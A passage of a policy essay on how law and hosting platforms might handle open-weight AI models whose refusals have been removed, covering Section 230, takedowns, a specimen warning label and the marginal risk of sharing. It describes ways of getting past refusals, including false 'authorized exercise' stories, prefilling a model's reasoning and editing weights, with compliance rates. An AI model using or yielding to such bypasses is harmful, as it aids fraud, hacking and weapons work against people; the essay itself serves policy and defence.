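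The Digital Services Act gives regulators an identifiable company to act against, which the AI Act's rules for models do not. A host outside the EU that serves European users must appoint a legal representative in the EU, and fines can reach 6% of global turnover. If legislators wanted hosts to remove certain models with their safeguards removed, they could use this existing enforcement system, but they would need to decide which models are illegal and define them clearly enough for a host's staff to recognize one from a report.

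### Section 230 and hosted weights

American law protects hosts more strongly. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The protection generally continues even after the website learns the material is harmful. No American court appears to have decided whether the law covers model weights.

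If the nurse sued the site that hosted the hobbyist's stripped model, the site would argue that weights are information, that the hobbyist provided them, and that her complaint is about the decision to publish them. It could cite *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about a website for gun advertisements. A man legally barred from having a gun had bought one through the website and used it to kill people. The court held that Section 230 protected the website, even though the plaintiff said its design made illegal sales easier.

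The nurse would reply that she is suing over a product, because a model does things when someone runs it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court in California let parents sue the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. The claim concerned Snap's design of its own product and did not depend on anything a user had published. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), another appeals court held that Section 230 does not protect the seller of a defective product. But it found that Amazon was not the seller of the headlamp, which a third party had sold through Amazon's site.

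These cases favor a host that only stores weights. Hugging Face did not design the stripped model and does not sell it, so *Lemmon* and *Erie* help the nurse only if a court extends them. Her argument would be stronger if the model ran in a Space, because Hugging Face supplies the computers that run models there. It would also be stronger if the site had recommended the model to the fraudster. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated a platform's recommendations as its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

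Even without Section 230, the nurse would have to show that the host owed her a duty and that she would have kept her money if the site had deleted the file. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because a terrorist group used their services and the companies failed to remove the group. That case concerned a terrorism statute, but a host could use similar reasoning against a claim that it had helped a fraudster.

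Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. The intellectual property exception puts copyright owners in a stronger position than victims of fraud. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face has a formal procedure for copyright complaints, under which an owner has 14 business days to take legal action if the uploader validly contests a notice. A developer that owned the copyright in its weights could use this procedure against copies with the safeguards removed, but it is doubtful that any developer owns such a copyright. Another federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it does not cover the models that make them.

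Congress could give hosts a narrower duty without repealing Section 230. For example, hosts could keep its protection only if they answer reports about a defined class of dangerous models within a set time. This would resemble the European system and have the same gap until legislators defined the class. It would also encourage hosts to accept every complaint, so the law would need a penalty for false complaints and a way for uploaders to appeal.

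### Duties for companies that run stripped models

A model service has more control than a hosting platform because the weights stay on its computers. In September 2026, abliteration.ai began offering a version of GLM-5.3 whose refusals it had weakened. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company sells access for tasks such as offensive hacking operations and security testing, but does not let customers download the weights. If someone misuses the model, abliteration.ai can close the account, and if the model proves too dangerous, the company can withdraw it without leaving copies with customers.

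Services that run models matter most for the largest ones. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. Even compressed to a quarter of that size, it would need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so most people who want to use a stripped model that large have to rent computers or pay a service to run it. Companies also sell access to image models. Wang and colleagues found two companies selling access to 3,930 of the models in their study.

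Counterterrorism researchers have proposed extending safety obligations to the companies that run open-weight models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Because that rule was about renting out computing power, it would not clearly cover a company that sells a model's answers. It also would not apply to American customers.

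A more useful rule would cover any company that sells access to a model it knows has had its safeguards removed, with duties that depend on what the model can do. For most models, the rule could require the company only to block a short list of requests, such as those for sexual material about children, and to respond to reports of abuse. For a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, it could also require the company to verify who its customers are and keep records for a limited time. The record-keeping duty would change the business of abliteration.ai, which promises customers that it keeps no data by default.

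Lawful customers would lose privacy, and some of them choose these services because nobody keeps their questions. Records can leak, and a novelist or a doctor may have good reasons to worry about that, so the heavier duties should apply only to models with dangerous abilities. Some customers would move to foreign services, but a company that wants paying customers, unlike a hobbyist, must stay easy to find and have a way to collect money. Civitai's experience suggests that payment companies could enforce such rules even where courts could not.

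### Whether takedowns reduce use

The strongest objection to relying on hosts is that copies of a model can stay available after a host removes it. Of the image models that Wang and colleagues found, about 12% were still accessible after being banned from their original sites, and 41% had copies on more than one site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) looked at models that 4chan users shared for making sexual images. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63% of the models there had been deleted from their original site at least once. The study concludes that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before they are published.

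These figures don't measure how often takedowns fail, because an archive for deleted models will contain many of them even if most takedowns succeed. To measure the failure rate, researchers would have to list everything a host deleted and then check how much of it is available elsewhere. Even if a copy survives, fewer people may download it once it moves from the first page of search results to an obscure archive.

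A few accounts produce most of the compressed copies, so supporters of takedowns can argue that a host could remove a large share by acting against only those accounts. But other people can run the same conversion programs and might quickly replace them. A host that closed mradermacher's account would also remove many ordinary models. 10a Labs did not measure whether other accounts filled the gap after Triangle104 disappeared from Hugging Face.

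Targeting popular models may work better than targeting prolific accounts. Only 12 of the models that Wang and colleagues studied had more than a million downloads, and one had more than 19 million. They also found that some makers put sensitive words in their models' descriptions so that stricter sites would block anyone from re-uploading the models without permission. That tactic makes sense only if moderation keeps some models off those sites.

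Download counts from before and after a removal would provide better evidence. Suppose a stripped model has 10,000 downloads a month from its main page and 1,000 from copies elsewhere. If the host deletes the main page and downloads of the copies rise to 6,000, total monthly downloads fall by about 45%, from 11,000 to 6,000, even though the model is still available.

Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because people lose interest in older models. Researchers would therefore need to compare the deleted model with a similar one that the host left alone. If the similar model's monthly downloads fell from 11,000 to 9,000 in the same period, researchers could expect that the deleted model's would have fallen to about 9,000 too. The takedown would then have prevented about 3,000 downloads a month, a third of the expected number.

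The GLM-5.3 case is a good place to try this because Hugging Face deleted one of Audnai's models and left another. The company has the download records and could compare how many people used the remaining versions of GLM-5.3 without safeguards before and after early October. It would need to count accounts as well as downloads, and the count would still miss private file-sharing.

A planned trial would give more reliable evidence than a single case. If Hugging Face were gating 200 stripped models, it could gate a randomly chosen half first and the rest three months later. Researchers could compare total downloads for the two halves, including copies on other sites. If gating cut downloads by a third and the drop lasted, that would justify asking hosts to do more. If downloads recovered within a week, hosts would do better to check models before publication, and legislators would have more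 reason to put the duties on model services.

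## The case for compulsory labels

A host has to know that a model is stripped before deciding what to do with it. The simplest way to find out is to make the uploader say so. A compulsory label would require anyone who publishes a stripped model to state that its refusals are gone, in a standard form that people and programs can read. The rule would not ban stripped models, so hobbyists could still publish them, and security testers and novelists could still download them.

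The label would mainly help developers who don't want a model with its safeguards removed. Suppose a company that makes homework software needs a small model that runs on school laptops. Its developer finds a compressed copy with a bland name and good mathematics scores, and builds a tutor on it. The page has no notice that someone removed the refusals two uploads earlier. The company finds out when a 13-year-old asks the tutor about self-harm and gets instructions. If the page had carried a one-line warning, the developer would have used the original model, which is also free.

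Nobody knows how often developers use a stripped model without knowing it. 10a Labs searched for applications that mention stripped models, so it would have missed these developers. It did find conditions that make the mistake easy, as it could not identify the original model behind 777 of its 12,360 repositories. These were mostly compressed copies with custom names and no link to a parent model.

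Most of a label would take a few minutes to write. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes how a language model can draft a model's documentation from sources such as its research paper and configuration file. Measuring how often a model refuses requests takes longer. At 15 seconds per answer, a computer would need 50 minutes to answer 200 test requests. Software can then grade the answers. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, GPT-5 agreed with human graders 99.3% of the time on whether a model had complied, and the larger gpt-oss model, which is free to download, agreed 94% of the time.

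### A specimen label

The model, its parent and the refusal test in this example are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Larkspur-12B-Unbound, version 1.0, November 20, 2026 |
| Original model | Larkspur-12B-Instruct, version 1.2, with the original file's fingerprint |
| Alteration | Direct weight editing to remove refusals |
| Reason | Fewer refusals in security testing and fiction |
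| Test | Harbor Refusal Test, version 3: 200 harmful requests, 50 on each of four subjects |
| Original model's result | 188 refusals (94%), 12 harmful answers, no unusable answers |
| This model's result | 6 refusals (3%), 188 harmful answers, 6 unusable answers |
| Refusals by subject, before and after | Weapons 49 and 1; fraud 46 and 0; hacking 45 and 1; self-harm 48 and 4 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, same as the original |
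| Contact | An email address that the host has verified |
| Tag for programs | safeguards: removed |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It lets a developer check which version the modifier started from. The label has to name the test because results depend heavily on which test is used. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, for example, did much better on the company's older test than on its harder one.

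Tests need to count unusable answers separately because removing refusals can damage a model. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6% of the modified models' answers were nonsense. If a test counted nonsense as refusal, a badly damaged model would look safe. A single average compliance rate would also hide large differences between subjects. In the same study, compliance with harmful instructions, such as requests to design phishing messages, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased content rose much less.

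The rule also has to deal with people who weaken a model by accident. On a 200-request test, a fall from 188 refusals to 180 could be chance, so it should not require a warning. A sensible rule would require the "removed" tag if the modifier set out to reduce refusals, or knew that the score had fallen by 20 percentage points or more. Anyone else who altered a model could choose "tested, largely intact" or "not tested since alteration". Someone who fine-tuned a model for customer service could truthfully pick the last option in seconds, and the homework company would know it had to run its own test.

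The tag is useful only if compressed copies of the model keep it. The conversion code in llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, already reads a model's documentation and copies authorship details into the compressed file, although users can override them. It could copy a safeguards tag in the same way. Redistributors would have to keep the label and add their own name, but not repeat the test. The host could also copy the tag automatically to any page that lists a tagged model as its parent. A label on one of huihui-ai's models would then reach more than nine compressed copies on average.

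### Model cards and bills of materials

Hugging Face could add such a label without building much. Each model page can display a model card, a text file with a block of metadata at the top. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can use the metadata to list the parent model, the licence, test results and any tags they like. The site also records whether a model is an adapter (a small add-on file), merge, quantized (compressed) version or finetune of its parent. None of these categories means that someone removed the safeguards, so a model without safeguards can be in the same category as a customer-service bot.

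All of this is voluntary. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* states that the cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". The site advises but does not require people who upload compressed copies to link to the original.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75% of the models had some safety-specific content. That figure may be too high, because the researchers' list of safety keywords includes ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "availability". They found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. User demand alone therefore does not seem to produce good labels, which is an argument for requiring them.

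Software companies use a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, to check for parts with known flaws. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate similar lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% included a licence, but only about 10% had anything in the safety risks field, and none had an entry for intended use.

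Some of the missing information is probably in prose that the tool could not sort into fields. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards. A person might find a warning there that a company's purchasing software would not detect. More prose might not help even a careful reader, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that cards often mention safety evaluation but rarely describe it in depth.

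Chae and colleagues propose a much fuller "safety card". It covers the parent model, the systems that influenced its training, its behavior under several kinds of harmful request, and a contact for safety concerns. Anyone who alters the model would have to update or replace the card. However, the card is voluntary, runs to several pages, and has no specific entry for deliberately removed refusals. Chae and colleagues acknowledge evidence that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform consumers, but reply that people who read model cards are more technically capable. That is a fair reply for professional developers, but even they are more likely to read one tag than several pages of checkboxes.

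### Disclosure laws and content labels

California comes closest to requiring modifiers to disclose what they did. *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024, archived by AGORA) took effect in January 2026 and covers people who substantially modify a generative AI system and offer it to the public, even for free. Fine-tuning counts if it materially changes how the system works. The modifier must summarize the data used and explain how the data serves the system's intended purpose.

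If a file of weights counts as a system, a hobbyist who removed refusals by fine-tuning would have to describe the training examples and their purpose, which comes close to admitting the removal. Someone who edited the weights directly might have only a set of test prompts to describe. The law doesn't require either of them to disclose whether the model still refuses any requests. Conventus Law, a legal publication, points out that the law requires "high-level" information without defining the term and provides no compliance mechanism.

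The change notice in Apache 2.0, the EU AI Act's one-third rule and H.R. 8094's exemption for fully open-source models leave similar gaps. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare focus on advanced models.

Most laws about AI labels concern marking content as AI-made, not informing developers about which requests a model will carry out. From January 1, 2027, California will forbid sites that offer model weights from knowingly providing a system that does not place disclosures in its output, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). An image model that no longer refuses any request could comply if it still marked its pictures, but an unaltered model with no marking function could not.

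The California rule is still a useful precedent because it bases hosts' duty on what they know about a model. According to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), the penalty is $5,000 per violation, and public lawyers such as the state attorney general can sue to collect it.

### Whose behavior a mandate would change

Hobbyists who deliberately remove a model's refusals usually advertise it, because it attracts users. A mandate would make them add test results and a standard tag, but users would rarely learn from the tag that the refusals had been removed, because the title usually says so already with a word such as "abliterated". The benefit would come later, when people compress the model or merge it with others and the original title can be lost.

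Careless modifiers would change their behavior more. Many have never considered whether fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards, and a compulsory field would at least make them answer the question. Redistributors who convert every kind of model would also change their behavior, mostly without effort. For example, Tensorblock, a three-person automated conversion service, made 127 of the compressed copies in the 10a Labs data. Its software could copy the tag to each converted model without anyone reading the original model's page.

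Malicious uploaders will leave the field blank or lie. Hosts could catch some of them by running their own refusal tests, although these tests are sometimes wrong. Hosts could not catch criminals who share models privately.

The effect on the whole market depends on how many uploaders belong to each group. Suppose that, of 100 stripped models, 80 already advertise the removal, 15 come from careless people and 5 from liars. If a mandate led the careless uploaders to label 12 of their models and the liars to label none, the number of models without a warning would fall from 20 to 8. But 5 of those 8, up from 5 of 20, would come from people hiding the removal. A developer who treated a missing label as proof of safety would be seriously mistaken, so purchasing software should treat a blank field as "not tested".

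### Enforcement against anonymous accounts

The host is the natural first enforcer because it controls the upload form. It could refuse to publish an altered model until the uploader had completed the field. Its staff could also help people correct their pages. For example, in *Add metadata and improve model card*, nielsr, a Hugging Face employee, proposed adding the missing licence and parent model to an uploader's page. A regulator would then need to check only whether the host had a working system, and could sue companies that ignored the rule.

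A legal duty to label would also make it easier for hosts to handle complaints. If someone reported an "uncensored" model, the host's staff could check whether its page had the label, without judging how dangerous the model was.

Fines per model would not suit hobbyists. If none of these models had the required form, a $5,000 fine for each would total $960,000 for huihui-ai's 192 original models and about $14.5 million for mradermacher's 2,905 compressed copies. These sums are far out of proportion to a missing form, and a regulator would struggle to collect them from a pseudonymous account.

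For individual uploaders, the threat of losing their audience would work better than a fine. The host could first give the uploader two weeks to complete the label, then attach a warning, then remove the page from search results and block downloads. It could suspend accounts that repeatedly gave false information. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the 20 most popular providers of modified models accounted for 85.8% of downloads, so the host could cover most downloads by starting with a few accounts. Suspension would hurt these providers because a replacement account would start with no followers, but it would barely affect someone who lied from a new account. Fines make more sense for companies, such as model services, that regulators can identify and that earn money from these models.

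### Advertising and the cost to honest uploaders

Modifiers could use a compulsory refusal score to advertise their models. Venice already promotes its Dolphin model with a reported refusal rate of 2.2%, and a standard test would let users rank every model with its safeguards removed by how rarely it refused. Modifiers might then compete to reach zero refusals. A standard tag could also make these models easier to find, including for people who don't know the term "abliterated".

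The host can limit this effect by showing the tag on each model's page and to software checking a named model, without offering it as a search filter. It could also publish results in bands, such as "under 10%", so that a modifier would gain nothing by reducing refusals from 3% to 1%. Someone could still collect the tags from every page and build a public ranking. But people who want these models can already find thousands of them by searching for ordinary words, so the label would probably not make them much easier to find.

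Honest uploaders would still do most of the work, because liars would skip it, so the duty should be small and match what each person knows. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) states the principle that obligations should reflect a person's "actual knowledge and control". A modifier knows that they removed the refusals, while a redistributor knows only what the parent page reveals and should have to pass that on but not to investigate. Neither should have to monitor what strangers do with the model. American courts might object to a compulsory statement on free-speech grounds, and a short factual label would be easier to defend than a long warning.

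The same essay describes how California corrected a rule that overburdened volunteers. A 2025 law required operating systems to collect users' ages and pass an age range to applications. Developers of free operating systems objected that many of their projects had no user accounts. Legislators then exempted people who distribute software under licences that let others copy, redistribute and modify it.

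An application that runs models on a home computer could use the age signal to block models tagged "safeguards: removed" on a child's account. Hugging Face's "not-for-all-audiences" notice does not check age, and visitors can click past it. A determined teenager could get around the block with another program, but it would protect a child whose ordinary chatbot happened to use a model without safeguards.

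Businesses could use the tag when checking products before they buy. The homework company's software could reject any stripped model unless a manager approved it, and its customers could demand proof of that check. This gives the label some force without any action by a regulator, because a school's refusal to buy an unchecked tutor threatens the company's income more directly than the remote prospect of a fine.

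The label could also become evidence in a lawsuit. If the homework company had used a model with a clear warning, it could hardly claim ignorance to the injured child's family. If the redistributor had deleted the warning, the company could show that the redistributor had misled it. A false label would be easier to prove than carelessness, because an expert could run the named test on the file and compare the results. Most honest modifiers already announce the removal in the model's title, but they may still fear that a label would create evidence against them. A legislature could reassure them by making a complete and accurate label count in their favor when a business ignores it. That protection should not apply to claims by people outside the chain, such as the retired nurse, who never had a chance to read the label.

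## Whether public sharing adds to the harm

A label helps developers avoid using a stripped model by accident, but a fraudster would see it as a reason to use the model. Whether anyone should do more than label these models depends on what the fraudster would do if nobody shared them. The fraudster might write scam messages with the help of a search engine, trick an ordinary model into writing them, or strip a model themselves. The marginal risk of a published stripped model is the harm people do with it minus the harm the same people would have done without it.

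### Marginal risk in numbers

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters download stripped models in a year, and each has a 5% chance of stealing $40,000. On average, they would steal $2,000 each, or $2 million in total. If nobody had published any stripped models, perhaps 700 of them would have done just as well with another tool, 200 would have used a worse one and succeeded 4% of the time, and 100 would have given up.

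Sharing adds nothing to the harm done by the 700. It adds $400 for each of the 200 and the full $2,000 for each of the 100 who would have given up, for a total of $280,000, or 14% of all the harm. Those 100 are a tenth of the group but account for most of the added harm. The marginal risk therefore depends much more on how many of the criminals a small obstacle would stop than on how many use stripped models.

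Removing a single model would make only a tiny difference, because nearly all the fraudsters would download one of the thousands still online. That difference is the relevant measure in a lawsuit against one hobbyist, since the $280,000 applies only to a rule covering every host.

Every position on responsibility depends on how much harm public sharing adds. If it adds close to none, punishing modifiers protects almost nobody, and holding only the user responsible looks sensible. A victim who sues a modifier has to show that the modified model made a difference. If criminals can easily remove the safeguards themselves, most of the danger comes from the original release of the weights, which strengthens the case for duties on the developer. Takedowns by hosts help only if some people don't look for the model elsewhere.

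The case for labels depends less on this question. The homework company in the earlier example didn't want a stripped model and wouldn't have made one. Without public sharing, its tutor would almost certainly have kept its refusals, so public sharing added nearly all the harm to the child.

### Willingness to answer

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared 20 modified models with five intact ones. The modified models came from a collection of 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj kept those that could run on a good home computer and appeared to have lost their safeguards, then ranked the candidates in each model family by size, with extra weight for recent releases. A DeepSeek model drafted the test requests, and Sokhansanj edited them into a final set of 50. The study avoided well-known safety tests because the people who modified the models might have trained them on those tests.

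The intact models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average and the modified ones with 80.0%. One intact model, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. Compliance among the modified models did not vary consistently with size. One with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, above several much larger ones.

These figures are weak evidence of how much the models would help a criminal. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and did not test whether the answers were correct, so a useless drug recipe would score the same as a working one. Some of the requests, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence, have little to do with crime in most countries. At least 14 of the 50 requests concern subjects that Chinese rules restrict.

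Nearly all the requests were also explicit about their purpose. A fraudster using a model with its safeguards intact can hide the purpose of a message, so the 61-percentage-point gap probably overstates what the fraudster would gain from one without safeguards.

A model's compliance with harmful requests matters most for crimes that need no expert knowledge. Almost any model that complies with a request for a fake bank notice can write a convincing one, but so can many people. For a crime that requires expert knowledge, the alternatives to using a model are worse, but the model's compliance is also weaker evidence that its output is useful.

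### A comparison with web search

The counterterrorism organization Tech Against Terrorism has come closer to measuring marginal risk, because it compared models' answers with what a person could find online. It listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 in a pilot, and published the results in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each model had one attempt at each request, with no follow-up questions or tricks.

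An AI agent set a baseline by running equivalent web searches and collecting what a competent person could have found in a similar time. About a third of the models' answers gave real help beyond that baseline. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went further than public sources.

Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their safeguards, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Even if both were among the 15, the other 13 still had their safeguards and also went beyond public sources on these weapons. A terrorist without access to a stripped model would still have had other models to try.

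The wording of the request mattered a great deal. When it stated a harmful purpose, the models complied 17% of the time. When the same request came from a supposed researcher, they complied 42% of the time. Stripping would therefore make a model about five times as compliant for a terrorist who is honest about the plan, but only a little more than twice as compliant for one who lies. (Both averages include the two stripped models, so the rates for intact models are slightly lower.)

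How much removing safeguards adds also varies by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about matters such as operational security, which includes avoiding detection. Removing safeguards can therefore add much more help with explosives than with these other matters.

Two models with their safeguards removed are too few to represent thousands, and their compliance rates do not measure how many of their answers were better than a web search. Allowing only one attempt also makes intact models look safer than they are, since a user can rephrase a request after a refusal.

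### GLM-5.3 and the cost of a refusal

Hacking is a better test of usefulness, because an attack either works or fails. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarizes results from the September study of GLM-5.3 by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic. In one test, the model built complete attacks on known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for a general release, succeeded in 56.

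In a second test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had succeeded in none. One researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them to read files on a visitor's computer.

Attackers can use a known flaw against anyone who has not yet updated their software. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) showed in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that even a short delay can matter. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model worked out what the fixes were for and built an attack.

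CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, scored more generously, counting the best of three attempts and giving partial credit. Under that scoring, GLM-5.3 got 61.1% on the browser test, against 100% for the best American model. According to Vonk, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models at hacking overall.

In separate simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues asked GLM-5.3 to carry out harmful tasks and tried three ways around its refusals, with 50 attempts for each variant:

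| Way around the refusals | Compliance | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| A false story that the attack is an authorized exercise | 64% | Any access to the model |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | 92% | Control over how the model runs |
| Removing the refusals from the weights | 100% | The weights, or someone else's stripped copy |

For a single request, a stripped copy is only slightly better than the intact model, which already agrees 92% of the time. Removing the safeguards matters more for a long job that the model does alone. If an attack had ten steps and the model had a 92% chance of agreeing to each, it would get through all ten without a refusal only 43% of the time. The user could retry each refused step but would have to keep watching, whereas a stripped model could be left to run overnight.

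Some models have even weaker safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. The unmodified model refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, so removing its safeguards could not have made it more willing to do them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". OpenAI's gpt-oss refuses much more reliably, so removing its safeguards makes a bigger difference to what a user can get, although it is also less capable than GLM-5.3.

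Fasano and colleagues mainly blame the release itself. In their assessment, Z.ai's weak safeguards have made malicious hackers considerably more capable.

Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so Anthropic's warning also serves its business. Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety work, while Anthropic says the model was released without meaningful safeguards. Both accounts could be true, because the safeguards may still have been easy to remove after two more weeks of work.

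### Crimes, demonstrations and forum talk

Researchers attacking test computers have shown what criminals could do. Investigators would need to know which model was involved, whether someone had removed its safeguards and where the criminal got it to establish what criminals have done with such models. Public accounts of AI-assisted crime often leave out at least one of these facts.

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI. They involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. This is strong evidence that violent people use AI, but the total covers tools of every kind and does not show how much models with their safeguards removed contributed.

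Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. Researchers at Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents. But an open-source agent can run on a model with its safeguards intact, or even on a closed model, so the attack is not clear evidence of harm from a shared model with its safeguards removed.

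Forum discussions are weaker evidence. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to trick GLM-5.2 into helping them. This shows interest in the model, but the hackers were discussing how to get past an intact model's refusals, which doesn't require a copy with its safeguards removed. The claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about researching explosives with an "uncensored" AI is more relevant, but it is one person's boast about a plan.

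The clearest harm to identifiable victims comes from altered image models, such as those behind the fake-nude websites in the San Francisco City Attorney's lawsuit. Public sharing probably adds a lot to this harm, because downloading a finished model takes a few minutes, while making one that reproduces a particular person's face takes photographs, computing power and some skill. This conclusion doesn't apply to text models, because substitutes for them are much easier to find.

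Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter *Interconnects*, thinks this weakens the case for banning them (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Lambert's observation is a fair reply to predictions of immediate disaster. But a month is a short time, and the victim of a break-in sees the attack, not the model that helped write it. Investigators would probably examine the tools used to attack a power grid, but they might not do so for thousands of small frauds. The observation is therefore better evidence about catastrophic harm than about cases like the retired nurse's.

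### Stripping at home or downloading a copy

Automation has made it much easier for people to remove a model's safeguards themselves. A journalist using no special tools except Heretic removed them from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites research from before Heretic in which a team needed only about an hour on a consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused. For a model of ordinary size, a published copy saves a determined criminal a few hours of work at most.

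Most people still prefer the published copy. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of modified models published by only 1,303 accounts. Weidmann's figures for Heretic average about 3,700 downloads per published model. These numbers leave out people who strip a model and keep it private, and they may count one person many times. The 43.1 million is also not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Even so, most users take a finished model, and some of them would not make their own.

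Other evidence also suggests that small conveniences matter. 10a Labs found that developers favored stripped models they could install with one command, and that new applications became more common as installation became easier. Chatbot developers have many other projects to choose from, so they may give up sooner than a committed criminal would. But fraud and harassment also attract opportunists, such as an angry teenager who would use a ready-made tool but might never bother to make one.

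Once someone publishes a model with its safeguards removed, everyone else can get it for free instead of paying to remove them, and this advantage grows with the size of the model. Anthropic spent about 2,200 hours of chip time, or $4,400, on removing GLM-5.3's safeguards. Vonk reports Anthropic's estimate that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Afterward the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

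GLM-5.3 needs data-center hardware, so its users also have to pay to run it. If it needed eight rented chips at the same $2 an hour each, a day's use would cost $384. Stripping its safeguards would then cost as much as three to eleven days of running the model. That expense would hardly matter to a government's hackers, but it might stop someone who only wanted to try an attack over a weekend.

How much a modified model adds to the harm also depends on whether similar versions are already public. The first good copy of a large model with its refusals removed saves everyone else the expense and work of removing them. The fiftieth adds very little unless it is smaller, more reliable or easier to install. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so even the first modifier may have brought the danger only slightly sooner. Still, a rule that treats all modifiers alike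 would overstate what most of them contribute.

Compressed copies can reach people whose computers could not run the original. Sokhansanj found that they made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the tracked downloads, which suggests that redistributors add less than the number of copies they publish implies. The 10.1% figure is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and may have missed many of the files. The redistributor mradermacher, best known for compressed copies, alone accounted for 21.5% of all downloads in the same data.

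A criminal without the skill or hardware to run a large model could also pay a service such as abliteration.ai, whose *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* page advertises a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed. Such services were rare a year earlier, when Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a site that gives customers access to many companies' models. If hosts removed the free downloads, some users would move to these services. That could reduce the harm even if every user switched, because a service can close an account.

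A weak stripped model can also be useful alongside a stronger intact one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a demonstration in which a team used an uncensored model to write basic malware, then used a more capable model with its safeguards in place to develop it into ransomware. Evaluating the two models separately would miss this kind of help.

Public sharing of stripped text models therefore probably adds some harm, but much less than one might infer from download counts or compliance rates. It adds the most when users would not have bothered to strip a model themselves, when a business uses a stripped model unknowingly, or when the model is both very capable and expensive to strip. It adds the least when the model is small and already has hundreds of stripped versions. This supports stricter rules for sharing the most capable models and light ones for the rest.

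### Evidence that would settle the question

A controlled trial could measure how much of the harm comes from removing a model's safeguards and how much comes from sharing the modified model. Researchers could divide 400 beginners into four equal groups and ask them to break into practice computers. The first group would have only a search engine, and the second would also have an open-weight model with its safeguards intact. The third would have the same model and permission to remove the safeguards themselves, while the fourth would receive a copy with the safeguards already removed.

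Suppose that, in groups of 100, 10 people succeeded with the search engine, 18 with the intact model, 27 in the group that had to strip its own and 30 with the finished copy. Stripping would matter, but sharing would add only three successes. If the group that had to strip its own had only 19 successes because most members gave up, sharing would account for 11 of the 12 successes added over the intact model. A real trial would need larger groups, because a difference of three in groups this size could easily be chance. It should also include models of several sizes and tasks other than hacking.

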